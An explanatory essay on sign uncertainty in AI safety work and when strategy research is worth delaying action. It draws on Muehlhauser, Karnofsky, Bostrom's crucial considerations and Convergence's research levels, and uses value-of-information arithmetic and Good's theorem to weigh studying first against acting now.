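# Strategy Research and Sign Uncertainty in AI Safety: When Studying Is Worth Delaying Action

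## What sign uncertainty is and what strategy research tries to do about it

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad, as opposed to not knowing how large the effect will be. People who try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI often face it because the outcome they care about is years away, and a policy that looks protective today may make that outcome worse. One response is strategy research, in which some people study which aims are worth pursuing, either before others pursue them or at the same time.

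The standard illustration of sign uncertainty is still a pair of questions from Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). It explains how Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, chose its grants on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society). Muehlhauser wanted the grants to improve the outcome of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first question is whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely. It might, but it might also favour development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. The second is whether faster AI progress in general would help or hurt. The resulting economic growth could make politics less zero-sum, but a faster pace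 would leave less time to build and test the safeguards that transformative AI needs.

Uncertainty about the size of a benefit is less of an obstacle to action than uncertainty about its sign. A charity that hands out malaria nets may not know whether they will save ten lives or a hundred, but it can still sensibly hand them out. Muehlhauser also distinguished uncertainty about tractability, which is whether people who pursue a goal have any chance of reaching it. A failed campaign for a new law wastes the campaigners' money and time, but a successful campaign for a harmful law also hurts other people, and the more capable the campaigners, the worse the result. Sign uncertainty therefore often pushed a goal below the return sought by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer. In his worked example, a one-in-five chance of harm halves the value of a grant. Open Philanthropy had met the problem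 more often in governance than in its grants for technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), though it arose there too.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, later worked at Open Philanthropy and then joined the AI company Anthropic, doubts that technical work is largely free of sign uncertainty. In a 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that alignment research might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or persuade them that they had solved a problem when they had not. Judged by its effect on the whole long-run future, he put the odds that a given project helps at "worse than 51/49". He had similar doubts about policy work, because most of it either concentrates control over AI or spreads it, and both carry serious dangers. His interviewer,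 Rob Wiblin, thought that some projects were nearer 60/40 if judged only over the next few decades, and Karnofsky mostly agreed that narrower aims justify more confidence. He also accepted that doubling every kind of safety work at once would probably do better than 51/49, since the mistakes of separate projects partly cancel out.

These odds are careful guesses rather than measurements, but the ways AI safety work could do harm are fairly concrete. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes bad regulation, political polarisation and safety research that speeds up AI as a by-product. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the field has done more good than harm so far, but he holds that estimate loosely.

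A wrong sign can stay hidden. A company learns that nobody wants its product when it runs out of money, but an AI safety project can have users, citations and funding while it does nothing about the risk or adds to it. Brinkman and colleagues (2026) call this "hidden failure" in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*.

### The two questions in 2026

Muehlhauser's questions have since moved from a funder's blog into national politics. In September 2026 President Trump rejected tighter regulation, arguing that slowing AI would let China gain an edge, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The same article reported an analysis that reached the opposite conclusion, that rules slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too because China's advances depend closely on the pace of progress in the United States.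 Both sides want the United States to be safe and ahead, but they expect opposite results from the same law. Much of their disagreement is about how far Chinese developers rely on American progress, a factual question that researchers could study.

China's willingness to restrain itself matters too, and the evidence on it is mixed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took opposite public positions in November. But a call for cooperation commits China to little, so it gives an American regulator little evidence of what Chinese companies would do after an American slowdown.

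Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had voiced similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge. By December Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, called this the most novel idea in Amodei's latest essay. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving, quotes both of Muehlhauser's questions to explain the funder's early caution. Berger and Oehlsen now see wider agreement about the worst risks, but still find substantial uncertainty about how different policies would affect those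 risks.

### Goals, and the considerations that overturn them

Tighter regulation is an example of an intermediate goal, which people in this field pursue because they expect it to improve the final outcome. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* places such goals between a broad aim, like reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a particular intervention. In global health, a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an intermediate goal. In late 2022, the think tank's researchers presented 53 candidate goals for AI governance to 229 people they had reason to think knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Two years earlier, Muehlhauser had declined to list any concrete goals because his expectations about where each would lead were still changing so much. He lacked strategic clarity, which means knowing well enough which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to commit large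 resources to them.

Direct work is work meant to change the world itself, such as advocacy, policy implementation or technical safety research. Technical safety research counts as direct work because it produces safer systems, whereas strategy research produces a better-founded view of what to aim for.

Sometimes a single argument or fact changes that view completely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a crucial consideration. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he described a walker in a forest who is working out how much water to carry and how to hold the most exact course, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. All the earlier adjustments are now worthless, and a crucial consideration does the same to a conclusion about where to direct effort.

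His longer example, nanotechnology, shows how a sign can flip more than once. One should fund the technology because it promises better medicine and cleaner energy. But it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps one should not. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible people will develop it, which is a reason to fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. Bostrom went on for several more steps and saw no reason to think he had reached the end. He added that the same pattern could fit other technologies with large benefits and large dangers, and it nearly fits the regulation question.

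Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect the long-run future. According to the *Macrostrategy* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Bostrom pioneered the field, and it was a core concern of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. In practice, the field is now mostly about how to steer the arrival of advanced AI.

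### Four levels, from values to implementation

Strategy research is the wider category, which Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for the research organisation Convergence, define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They place it second in a chain of four levels, each of which gives the next something to work on.

Their examples can be used to follow one AI problem from values to implementation. At the level of values, a person asks what to care about, and might settle on minimising existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. At the level of strategy, she asks which aims would best serve that goal. One possible answer is to reduce the competition around human-level AI. Tactics research takes that aim as given and studies how to achieve it, for instance how the American and Chinese governments could come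 to trust each other and cooperate on AI. Implementation is the action people then take, which here might mean arranging talks between officials or drafting an agreement.

Muehlhauser's questions raise doubts about strategy that good work at lower levels, such as tactics, does not remove. If less competition would leave one project with power that nobody could check, a danger Wiblin and Karnofsky both take seriously, better tactics for reducing competition would bring that outcome sooner. People who skip the strategy level still act on a strategy, but one they have not examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the familiar example of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important.

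The chain is a simplification. There is no sharp line between strategy and tactics, and strategy research needs a lot of factual information about the world, such as how much Chinese AI progress depends on American progress. A commenter objected that the model runs only from values down to action. Rozendal agreed that the process is really iterative and that people at the upper levels need a lot of feedback from the lower ones. If strategists learn much of what they need from people who are trying things out, they cannot finish their research before anyone acts.

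### Who does this work

Few people do strategy research. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote the career review *Macrostrategy research* in April 2026 for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. The review estimates that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. This figure isn't based on a census, and the field has no agreed name that could be used to count its members, but the size of its best-known group makes the estimate plausible.

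That group is Forethought, which 80,000 Hours regards as the clearest case of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy. It started in mid-2024 with money from two wealthy donors. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Operations Associate / Manager*, lists 15 staff, not all of them researchers. Forethought has modelled how fast AI might drive further progress in AI and in industry, examined how a small group could use AI to seize power, and argued for improving the future as well as preventing extinction. It has no house view, and its researchers may publish work their colleagues strongly dispute. According to its *Careers* page, one staff member's job is to turn the research into change, for example by commenting on AI companies' policies and working with think tanks on draft legislation. For comparison, GovAI, which studies AI governance, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025.

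Among the other organisations in the career review, the AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts of how advanced AI might develop, and researchers at ACS Research work on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. Redwood Research works mostly on controlling and aligning AI systems and publishes some work on broader strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk has an agenda on "strategic readiness", and the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute each have a team concerned with what a good future would look like. Rethink Priorities had set up an AI strategy team that had published nothing by April; an older team there studies wider questions of priority, mostly outside AI. Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving make grants as well as doing research. Coefficient Giving's relevant team plans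 for short timelines, in which transformative AI arrives soon.

Some of the people who study which goals deserve funding also help distribute it. This small group can act on its conclusions quickly, even when they are mistaken.

### Four ways to respond

Someone unsure whether a plan would do more good than harm can act now on their best guess. Rozendal and colleagues favour research, but accept that acting may be better if a dangerous development is close, or if others are about to take a step that is hard to reverse, such as adopting a premature national AI policy.

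She can study first, and hold back the larger commitment until the direction of its effect is clearer.

She can act on a small scale to learn. Outsiders can't easily tell how receptive officials are to warnings about AI, so she may learn more from a few meetings than from a long paper. Rozendal and colleagues suggest that AI policy work should for now concentrate on the near and medium term, where it would still yield useful information at a much lower risk of lasting damage. Berger and Oehlsen say the funder Coefficient Giving currently takes a similar approach, testing different theories about how change happens and adapting as it learns.

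Or she can punt, deliberately leaving a question until better tools or more researchers are available. Advanced AI may make strategy questions easier, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons not to go into macrostrategy now. But it responds that nobody knows how long the opportunity to act on each problem will last, and that it would be unwise to count on AI automating this kind of research soon.

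A funder or a whole field can do several of these at once, and 80,000 Hours recommends a portfolio for that reason. Rozendal and colleagues would put the next unit of effort into strategy but keep some people on tactics and implementation, partly because trial runs can settle strategic questions and partly because people with practical skills can respond quickly once a strategic question is answered. Individuals have less room to divide their effort, since a researcher who spends a year on macrostrategy can't spend it drafting a bill or testing a model. With only dozens of people in the field, a handful of such decisions changes its size noticeably. Most of the disagreement is therefore about where the next person, or the next million dollars, should go.

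## What a study is worth when an action might do harm

A footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 post illustrates Muehlhauser's point about harm with an example that can also be used to put a price on research. In the example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If 20 of those 60 percentage points become a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. Muehlhauser called this ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The difference between no effect and harm matters especially to a funder like his, which accepted that many grants would achieve nothing so long as a few achieved a great deal. Such a funder can tolerate far more grants that do nothing than grants that do damage.

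If an adviser could tell the funder for certain whether the grant would do harm, the funder would refuse it in the harmful fifth of cases and make it in the rest. This would raise the expected result to 40 units and recover the missing 20, so the warning is worth as much as the grant itself. This gain is the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the decision-maker learns something first. No real study can be worth more than a perfect one on the same question, so a study of whether this grant would do harm is worth at most 20 units.

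The ceiling on a study's value depends on what else the money could do. The example so far has assumed that a refused million goes unspent. Suppose instead that the funder has a safe alternative worth 40 units, which it would choose without a study. If a study gave perfect warning of harm, the funder would switch to the risky grant whenever no warning came, because the grant is then worth 50. Its expected value would rise from 40 to 48, so the warning is worth only 8. The warning is worth most, 24 units, when the alternative is worth 20, the same as the risky grant's expected value without a study. It is worth nothing when the alternative is worth 50 or more.

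### A study that makes mistakes and takes time

Real researchers miss some harmful grants and reject some good ones, and while they work the funder waits. Three numbers describe this. Let s be the probability that the study leads to a warning when the grant would do harm, f the probability of a false warning when the grant would do good, and d the fraction of all effects, good and bad, that the funder loses by waiting. If the funder follows the advice and has no other use for the money, the expected value is:

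(1 − d) × [40(1 − f) − 20(1 − s)]

The first term in the square brackets is the benefit left after the researchers wrongly reject some good grants, and the second is the harm from the bad grants they miss. Suppose they catch half of the harmful grants and wrongly reject a tenth of the good ones. The brackets then come to 36 − 10 = 26, against 20 for acting at once. If waiting loses a tenth of all effects, the expected value of studying first is 23.4, so the study is worth doing. If waiting loses three tenths, the expected value is 18.2, and the funder should act at once. The two choices are equal when d, the fraction lost by waiting, is about 0.23.

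If we assume, crudely, that every year before transformative AI offers the same chance to influence events, we can convert that figure into years. A one-year study then uses up a third of the total opportunity when three years remain and a thirtieth when thirty remain. With these error rates, the study is worth the delay only if transformative AI is more than about four years and four months away. The years are unlikely to matter equally, though, and a funder who expects the last ones to matter most can justify waiting longer.

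The formula is also tilted toward delay, because in it waiting reduces the harm as much as the benefit. If a late grant did less good but just as much harm, the break-even point would drop from 0.23 to about 0.17.

### One finding, fifty grants

A finding about strategy usually applies to more than one grant. Suppose fifty grants all promote tighter regulation, so one answer about its sign applies to all of them. At d = 0.1, the study adds 3.4 units to each grant, or 170 in total. At Muehlhauser's better price of $25,000 a unit, the study would be worth up to $85,000 if it guided one grant and $4.25 million if it guided fifty. This is the argument for funding a few strategy researchers in a field where many people act on the same assumptions.

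However, a larger scale does not make delay easier to justify. Delaying fifty grants loses fifty times as much value as delaying one, and the break-even point stays at d = 0.23. At d = 0.3, the funder loses 90 units by waiting for the study.

A funder can avoid most of this loss by studying and acting at the same time. Suppose it planned to make ten grants a year for five years, and the study takes one year. The first ten grants, made without the findings, are worth 200 units, and the other forty, made with them, are worth 1,040. The total is 1,240 units, compared with 1,000 without the study. Making no grants until the study is done would yield 1,300 units minus whatever is lost to the delay, so it is better only if the delay loses less than about 5% of that value. But studying and acting together works this well only if the first ten grants do no harm beyond their own results. If they are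 enough to get a bad law passed, the advice on the other forty comes too late to prevent it.

### When no finding would change the decision

A study is worth nothing if the funder would do the same thing whatever the researchers found. *Welfare Analysis Meets Research Prioritization* applies this rule to public policy, where further research to inform a choice is not worth pursuing if the choice would be the same across the whole range of current estimates.

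Doubt about whether a grant will do harm is not enough to make research valuable. If the chance of harm is 5% instead of 20%, the grant is worth 35 units. With the same error rates as before, a funder who obeyed every warning would expect only 33.5, because false warnings would now lose more value than true ones save. The funder should therefore make the grant even after a warning, so the study has no value and any time it takes is a loss.

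Learning a quantity that seems important can also be worth little. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* calculates the value of knowing the true cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, to someone dividing money among charities that GiveWell recommends. The information was worth very little unless the decision involved trillions of dollars.

Research can also fail to change a decision because the people in charge ignore it. Let u be the probability that the funder follows the advice, and suppose that otherwise it waits for the study and then makes the grant regardless. The expected value becomes (1 − d)(20 + 6u). If delay loses a tenth of the value (d = 0.1), the study is worthwhile only if the funder follows the advice more than about 37% of the time. This condition probably matters more for governments and AI companies than for the foundations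 that commission strategy research, since a foundation that pays for a study has already shown some interest in the answer.

### Good's theorem

The first formula assumes that the funder always follows the study's advice. Suppose the researchers decide by tossing a coin, so that s and f are both 0.5. The formula gives 10 units before any delay, half of what the funder would get by acting at once. But a funder who knew about the coin would ignore the advice and still get 20. More generally, if the funder is free to disregard a study, its expected value before any delay can't be negative.

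In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general version, that a decision-maker who has precise probabilities and maximises expected value never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

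The study with s = 0.5 and f = 0.1 shows how the proof works. Before the study, the funder can divide the grant's expected value according to whether a warning will come:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the grant | −6 | 26 | 20 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose after the study | 0 | 26 | 26 |

Under "Warning", good grants that the researchers wrongly reject contribute 4 units and harmful grants that they catch contribute −10. A funder who acts now must pick one row for both columns, and the better row totals 20. Waiting for the study lets the funder pick the better row in each column.

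The general proof is the same step with more rows and columns. Let P(e) be the probability of finding e, and V(a, e) the expected value of action a given that finding. Without the study, the decision-maker does best by choosing the single action a that maximizes the sum of P(e) × V(a, e) over all findings. After the study, she chooses the action with the highest V(a, e) for the e she found. Each term in the sum is then at least as large as before, so the total is too. The total is strictly larger if some possible finding would make a different action better.

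Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income could impose the best single tax regime on the whole United States, or give each state the regime that maximizes its income. The second plan cannot produce a lower total, because each state's income is at least as high as under the first.

Several assumptions of Good's theorem fail in ordinary research. "Free" evidence takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunity, so the theorem does not cover a study that delays action when d is above zero. Gathering the evidence must also not change the payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who declines to read a summary first because it names the villain and would spoil the novel. In another of his cases, a predictor fills two boxes with money according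 to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window first. A strategy study could also change the payoffs if a rival company sped up on hearing that a funder was considering support for a slowdown.

Good also assumed that the decision-maker will revise her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action given those beliefs, and that she knows this in advance. A funder that expects to be swayed by a well-written but weak paper cannot be sure it will do both.

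The possible findings must also be distinct, so that exactly one of them is true and the decision-maker learns which. Ahmed and Salow dispute this assumption with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. She can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, so she would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of what she learns, but they think the disagreement itself shows that Good's theorem is not a platitude. The more modest rule they propose is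 to make your action depend on the answer to a question, and to gather evidence when that is a way of doing so.

The theorem also assumes precise probabilities, and it can fail for people with imprecise credences, who hold a range of probabilities instead of one number. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is about what the decision-maker expects, given her own opinion of the evidence. Suppose the funder believes that s is 0.5 and f is 0.1, but both are really 0.2. It will follow the warnings and average 16 units a grant, before counting any delay, instead of the 20 it would get by ignoring them.

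### How health economists use the method

Health economists have the most developed methods for estimating what a study is worth. They start from a decision, such as whether to introduce a cancer screening programme, and work out which uncertainty could most easily make that decision wrong. Minelli and Baio (2015) describe the steps in *Value of Information*. A statistical model combines the evidence on how often the test misses cancers or raises false alarms, how common the disease is, and what treatment costs and achieves. An economic model turns these estimates into total costs and quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Analysts then apply a threshold for what the health service will pay per quality-adjusted life year, which in Britain was £20,000 to £30,000 at the time.

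Analysts then estimate the value of information by varying all the estimates within their plausible ranges and recording how often, and by how much, the preferred choice changes. If most of the serious mistakes come from uncertainty about the test's accuracy, a study of accuracy should come before a study of treatment costs. Screening is a fair parallel to sign uncertainty because false alarms can shorten healthy people's lives, and a programme with too many of them could do net harm.

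The results still depend on choices that data cannot settle. A government that counts lost working time may find that research on lost working time should come first, while the same research is irrelevant to a health service that counts only its own spending. Minelli and Baio also found that agencies deciding whether to adopt treatments had taken up the method much more than the institutions that choose which research to fund. Fleurence and Selby, in *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?*, found that research funders did not routinely use quantitative methods to set priorities. The method has been slow to spread even in medicine, where trials are common and analysts can count patients, so its absence from AI strategy is not surprising.

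### Models of catastrophic risk and AI

No published model appears to calculate the value of AI strategy research in this way. The closest is Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017), on global catastrophic risk (GCR). It lists AI among the risks that could matter later, but its calculation covers only asteroids, dark comets that telescopes struggle to detect, and nuclear war.

The model includes two ways to reduce these risks. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion, and storing a year's food for all of humanity costs $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumed that each measure cuts the risks it applies to by between 10% and 90%. The annual probability of nuclear war ranges from zero to one in a thousand, with one in ten thousand the most likely value. A computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and compared how much risk each measure removed per dollar. The estimated value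 of perfect information was $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

The two figures show how much the value of research depends on which risks an analyst includes, but they are a poor guide to AI. Neither measure can make a catastrophe more likely in Barrett's model, so the figures estimate the value of learning the size of an effect whose sign is already known. The model also keeps probabilities constant over time and does not explicitly include losses from delay. The $400 million figure is also hard to interpret. Asteroid tracking was the better choice in 99.9% of the draws when nuclear war was left out, so perfect information should have been worth very little by the usual definition. Barrett used a different formula, under which research can have value even when it is not expected to change the best option.

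Rethink Priorities has built a tool for comparing the cost-effectiveness of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, with a function for evaluating research projects. The function's inputs are the chance that the research influences a funder, how much better the funder then spends its money, how long the influence lasts and what the research costs. With some inputs, research beats giving directly to highly effective programmes even if the influence lasts a year or less. But nobody has good data on the chance that AI strategy research influences a funder.

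Some forecasting research deals more directly with AI but is less closely tied to decisions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. The interviews produced 75 questions about future events that might change a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how far it would shift their estimate. The researchers expressed the result as a share of what a person would learn from being told whether extinction will happen.

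The best question, which scored 6.34%, asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and be met with an ineffective response, so a yes would come only after those deaths. The second-best question scored 3.55%, and the best of the popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. The scores come from only eight people making very difficult forecasts, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but they suggest that even well-chosen questions would settle only a small part of the uncertainty.

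McCaslin and colleagues called this measure the value of information, but it measures only how much beliefs would change, without regard to decisions. A funder could learn that the danger from AI is ten times greater than it had thought and still not know whether tighter regulation would reduce it. The stakes of the decision would be higher, but the sign of regulation's effect would be as uncertain as before.

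### Four quantities in dispute

When no model supplies the inputs, people who disagree about strategy research mostly disagree about four quantities. For example, the study from earlier, with s at 0.5, f at 0.1 and a tenth of the value lost to delay, raised the value of the grant from 20 to 23.4.

The margin is thin, and a modest drop in how informative the research is would remove it. If the researchers catch 30% of harmful grants instead of half, the value falls to 19.8 and the funder should act at once. The claim that research cannot settle the sign of AI policies amounts to saying that s is hardly larger than f. People who want strategy research to come first think s is much larger than f, at least for some questions.

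How much action follows the research matters as much. The study is not worth its cost if the funder follows the advice less than about 37% of the time, but it is worth many times its cost if one answer guides fifty grants. Critics who say research has replaced action believe the first case is more common.

How much is lost by delaying action depends largely on how soon transformative AI will arrive, and on whether anyone has to wait for the study at all. Someone who expects it soon can accept every other number in the example and still reject the study.

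The last quantity is how much of the same information we could get another way. If a small trial of the policy would have raised the value of the grant to 23, the study adds 0.4 units, not 3.4. People who would rather learn by acting expect trials to teach more than papers do, and those who would leave most strategy questions for later expect better AI to answer them at a fraction of the cost.

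## The view that strategy research should come first

People who want strategy research to come first think that one new argument can make a whole field's plans worthless. Their case begins with Nick Bostrom's experience that conclusions about the far future keep reversing. By 2017 this argument had led a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute to advise that most AI policy work should wait.

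### Plans that keep reversing

Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations about the same aim that point in opposite directions. In his simplest example, a citizen plans to vote because one candidate is better. Then she notices that a single vote almost never decides an election, so she could put her time to better use. But a president affects millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million of deciding the result makes voting worthwhile. Next she reasons that her vote matters only in a close election, when about half the voters pick the wrong candidate. Either the candidates are about equally good or voters are very poor judges, so she may as well stay at home. She thinks she judges better than most people, so she decides to vote after all, until she remembers that nearly everybody thinks the same of themselves. Bostrom added a few more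 steps, some about her friends' opinion of her, before stopping at an arbitrary point.

The nanotechnology example follows the same pattern. Its fourth step was that extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom took the next step from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which is that nobody will prepare seriously until a huge development project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts from a lower base and takes longer, leaving more years for serious preparation. On this argument, funders should push for a huge project at once. The step after that concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the danger from AI. If humanity must eventually face both, it should face superintelligence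 first, so funders should oppose nanotechnology. The last step is that a small group opposing nanotechnology would antagonise scientists without slowing them much, so it should befriend them and press for safeguards instead.

That last piece of advice holds whether the world needs nanotechnology sooner or later, because it depends on what a small group can achieve, which is easier to find out. So people can sometimes act before they have settled every consideration, by choosing an action whose value doesn't depend on the disputed sign.

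Bostrom offered several explanations for why ladders turn up so often here. Billions of people have tried to live good lives and have learned from the results, but nobody has comparable experience of steering the far future. The goal is also hard to define, for instance if the universe is infinite. Humanity may be close enough to a turning point to influence it, but too far away to see how. And people may only recently have acquired the intellectual tools for finding crucial considerations, in which case more searching should turn up more of them.

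The value of discovering one more consideration depends on how many remain undiscovered. Suppose a funder can push for a policy or against it, and gains one unit by choosing correctly and loses one by choosing wrongly. Each undiscovered consideration has an independent one-in-five chance of reversing the verdict. If one remains, the expected value of acting falls from 1 to 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). If three remain, it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. Discovering the first of the three raises it to 0.36, the second to 0.6 and the last to 1.

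If ten considerations remain undiscovered, however, finding one raises the expected value only from 0.006 to 0.010. On these assumptions, research is worth a great deal when few considerations remain and almost nothing when many do, and nobody knows how many remain. The case for research is stronger if later considerations tend to be weaker than earlier ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

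In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the point to AI, writing that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", and that this uncertainty concerns central matters as well as details. He concluded that strategic analysis has particularly high expected value because it would help people direct their later efforts.

### What Bostrom would do in the meantime

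Bostrom expected people to act before reaching the top of the ladder. He compared the problem to chess. A player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so she looks some moves ahead and judges the position by rough features, such as how many pieces she has and whether her king is safe. For the far future, his rough measure was the probability of an acceptable outcome, and maximising it in practice means minimising existential risk. This is still too general to guide most decisions, so he looked for signposts, more concrete things that people could want more or less of.

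A good signpost has to be easy to observe, and people have to be fairly sure whether moving toward it is good. "Maximise expected value" is certainly a good aim, but it doesn't help with any particular choice. The number of people in a room is easy to count, but nobody knows whether increasing it would be good. Bostrom offered his own signposts tentatively and expected disagreement.

| Signpost | Bostrom's guess in 2014 | His reason or doubt |
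|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Slower progress | Leaves more time to prepare, and means that AI's builders need more understanding |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | Less funding | His own research group disagreed about it |
| The leading AI project's lead over the second | Many years, ideally | The leader could slow down at the end to add safety measures |
| Synthetic biology | Slower progress | Could threaten humanity's existence, but might also help to enhance human intelligence |
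| Economic growth | Unclear | People who had thought hard about it made different guesses |
| Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes | More, with great uncertainty | Small catastrophes might prompt better safeguards |

He also wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, slower progress in nanotechnology, and faster progress in controlling AI and in biologically enhancing human intelligence. He thought international peace and cooperation looked good, and he called the growth of the effective altruism movement robustly good. That last judgment looks less certain now, given Schmied's point that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of leading AI companies. A long lead for one project would also risk unchecked power.

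The case for strategy research depends on large stakes as well as an uncertain sign, because one can doubt the sign of almost any action. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves her colleagues some time. If its main effect is to slightly speed up progress towards AI, she may have made the world worse in expectation. But the mailing list could do too little good or harm to justify studying its sign.

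Bostrom suggested that people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration do a little of several things. They should avoid hasty action, especially action they can't undo, and do more analysis. When a new argument seems to change everything, they should change their estimates by less than it seems to warrant, since another argument may follow. Someone torn between moral theories could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. People can also give more weight to nearer and more convenient aims while the larger question is unsettled, and help civilisation become better at deliberating. Bostrom thought that improving deliberation looked good on almost any view, but admitted that a crucial consideration could overturn this too.

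### An S-curve for each kind of research

Rozendal and colleagues turned Bostrom's point into advice for a whole field. They define strategic uncertainty as not knowing which actions are valuable, insignificant or harmful. Strategy research is most valuable to a community that knows roughly what it wants, doesn't expect that to change, and doesn't yet know how to achieve it. In 2019 they thought this described people trying to reduce existential risk. They cited the earlier realisations that AI and synthetic biology might threaten humanity's existence as evidence that such research is worthwhile. They also thought that answering several open questions, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, would probably change priorities.

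A follow-up by Convergence Analysis, their organisation, breaks the work into parts. Researchers map the possible actions and their consequences, combine actions into strategies, model what each strategy would cause, and choose between them. Mapping should normally come early, because researchers can't weigh consequences they haven't thought of. They might overlook, for example, that a melodramatic warning could make officials dismiss the next one. In the comments, one author suspected that mapping is harder than it looks, since people easily overestimate how much they have mapped.

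Rozendal and colleagues expect the total value of research at each level (values, strategy or tactics) to follow an S-curve as work accumulates. Progress is slow at first because the level above is still unclear and researchers have not yet agreed on concepts or central questions. It speeds up when they can tell which questions are relevant and each answer suggests several more. It slows again when they have solved the big questions or found them intractable, and by then the next level down is the better place to work. As a rule of thumb, Rozendal and colleagues suggest working at the highest level where new information still makes the most difference, which they believed was strategy.

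The S-curve is a conjecture that they did not fit to any data, and it is in tension with their conclusion. They argued that strategy research is highly valuable because the field is immature, but at the immature end of an S-curve the next piece of work adds little. On the logistic curve, the standard mathematical version, work in a field that has reached 2% of its eventual value adds about a thirteenth as much as the same work at the midpoint. They could reply that early work brings the steep part closer, which is a fair answer if the steep part exists.

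Max, a commenter with long experience of these questions, thought researchers had almost exhausted the crucial considerations they could reliably find with this kind of work, although many more probably exist. In the model's terms, he placed the field near the end of the curve, while Convergence placed it earlier. Slow progress doesn't show which is right, because progress is slow at both ends. It is a reason to persist if the field is young, but to move on to tactics if the field is exhausted. Max said Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years.

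Rozendal and colleagues accepted that a close danger can be a reason to act at once. But they were reluctant to act as if human-level AI were near, because hurried steps, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do lasting damage. They also accepted that there might already be enough strategic knowledge and too few people willing to use it, in which case lobbying would be a better use of money than strategy research.

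### Does strategy research seldom do harm?

Rozendal and colleagues also think strategy research is the safer option, because its advice is general and people can correct it before anyone carries it out. Researchers can change direction as they learn more. By contrast, someone who approaches the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, could make a government less willing to take existential risk seriously.

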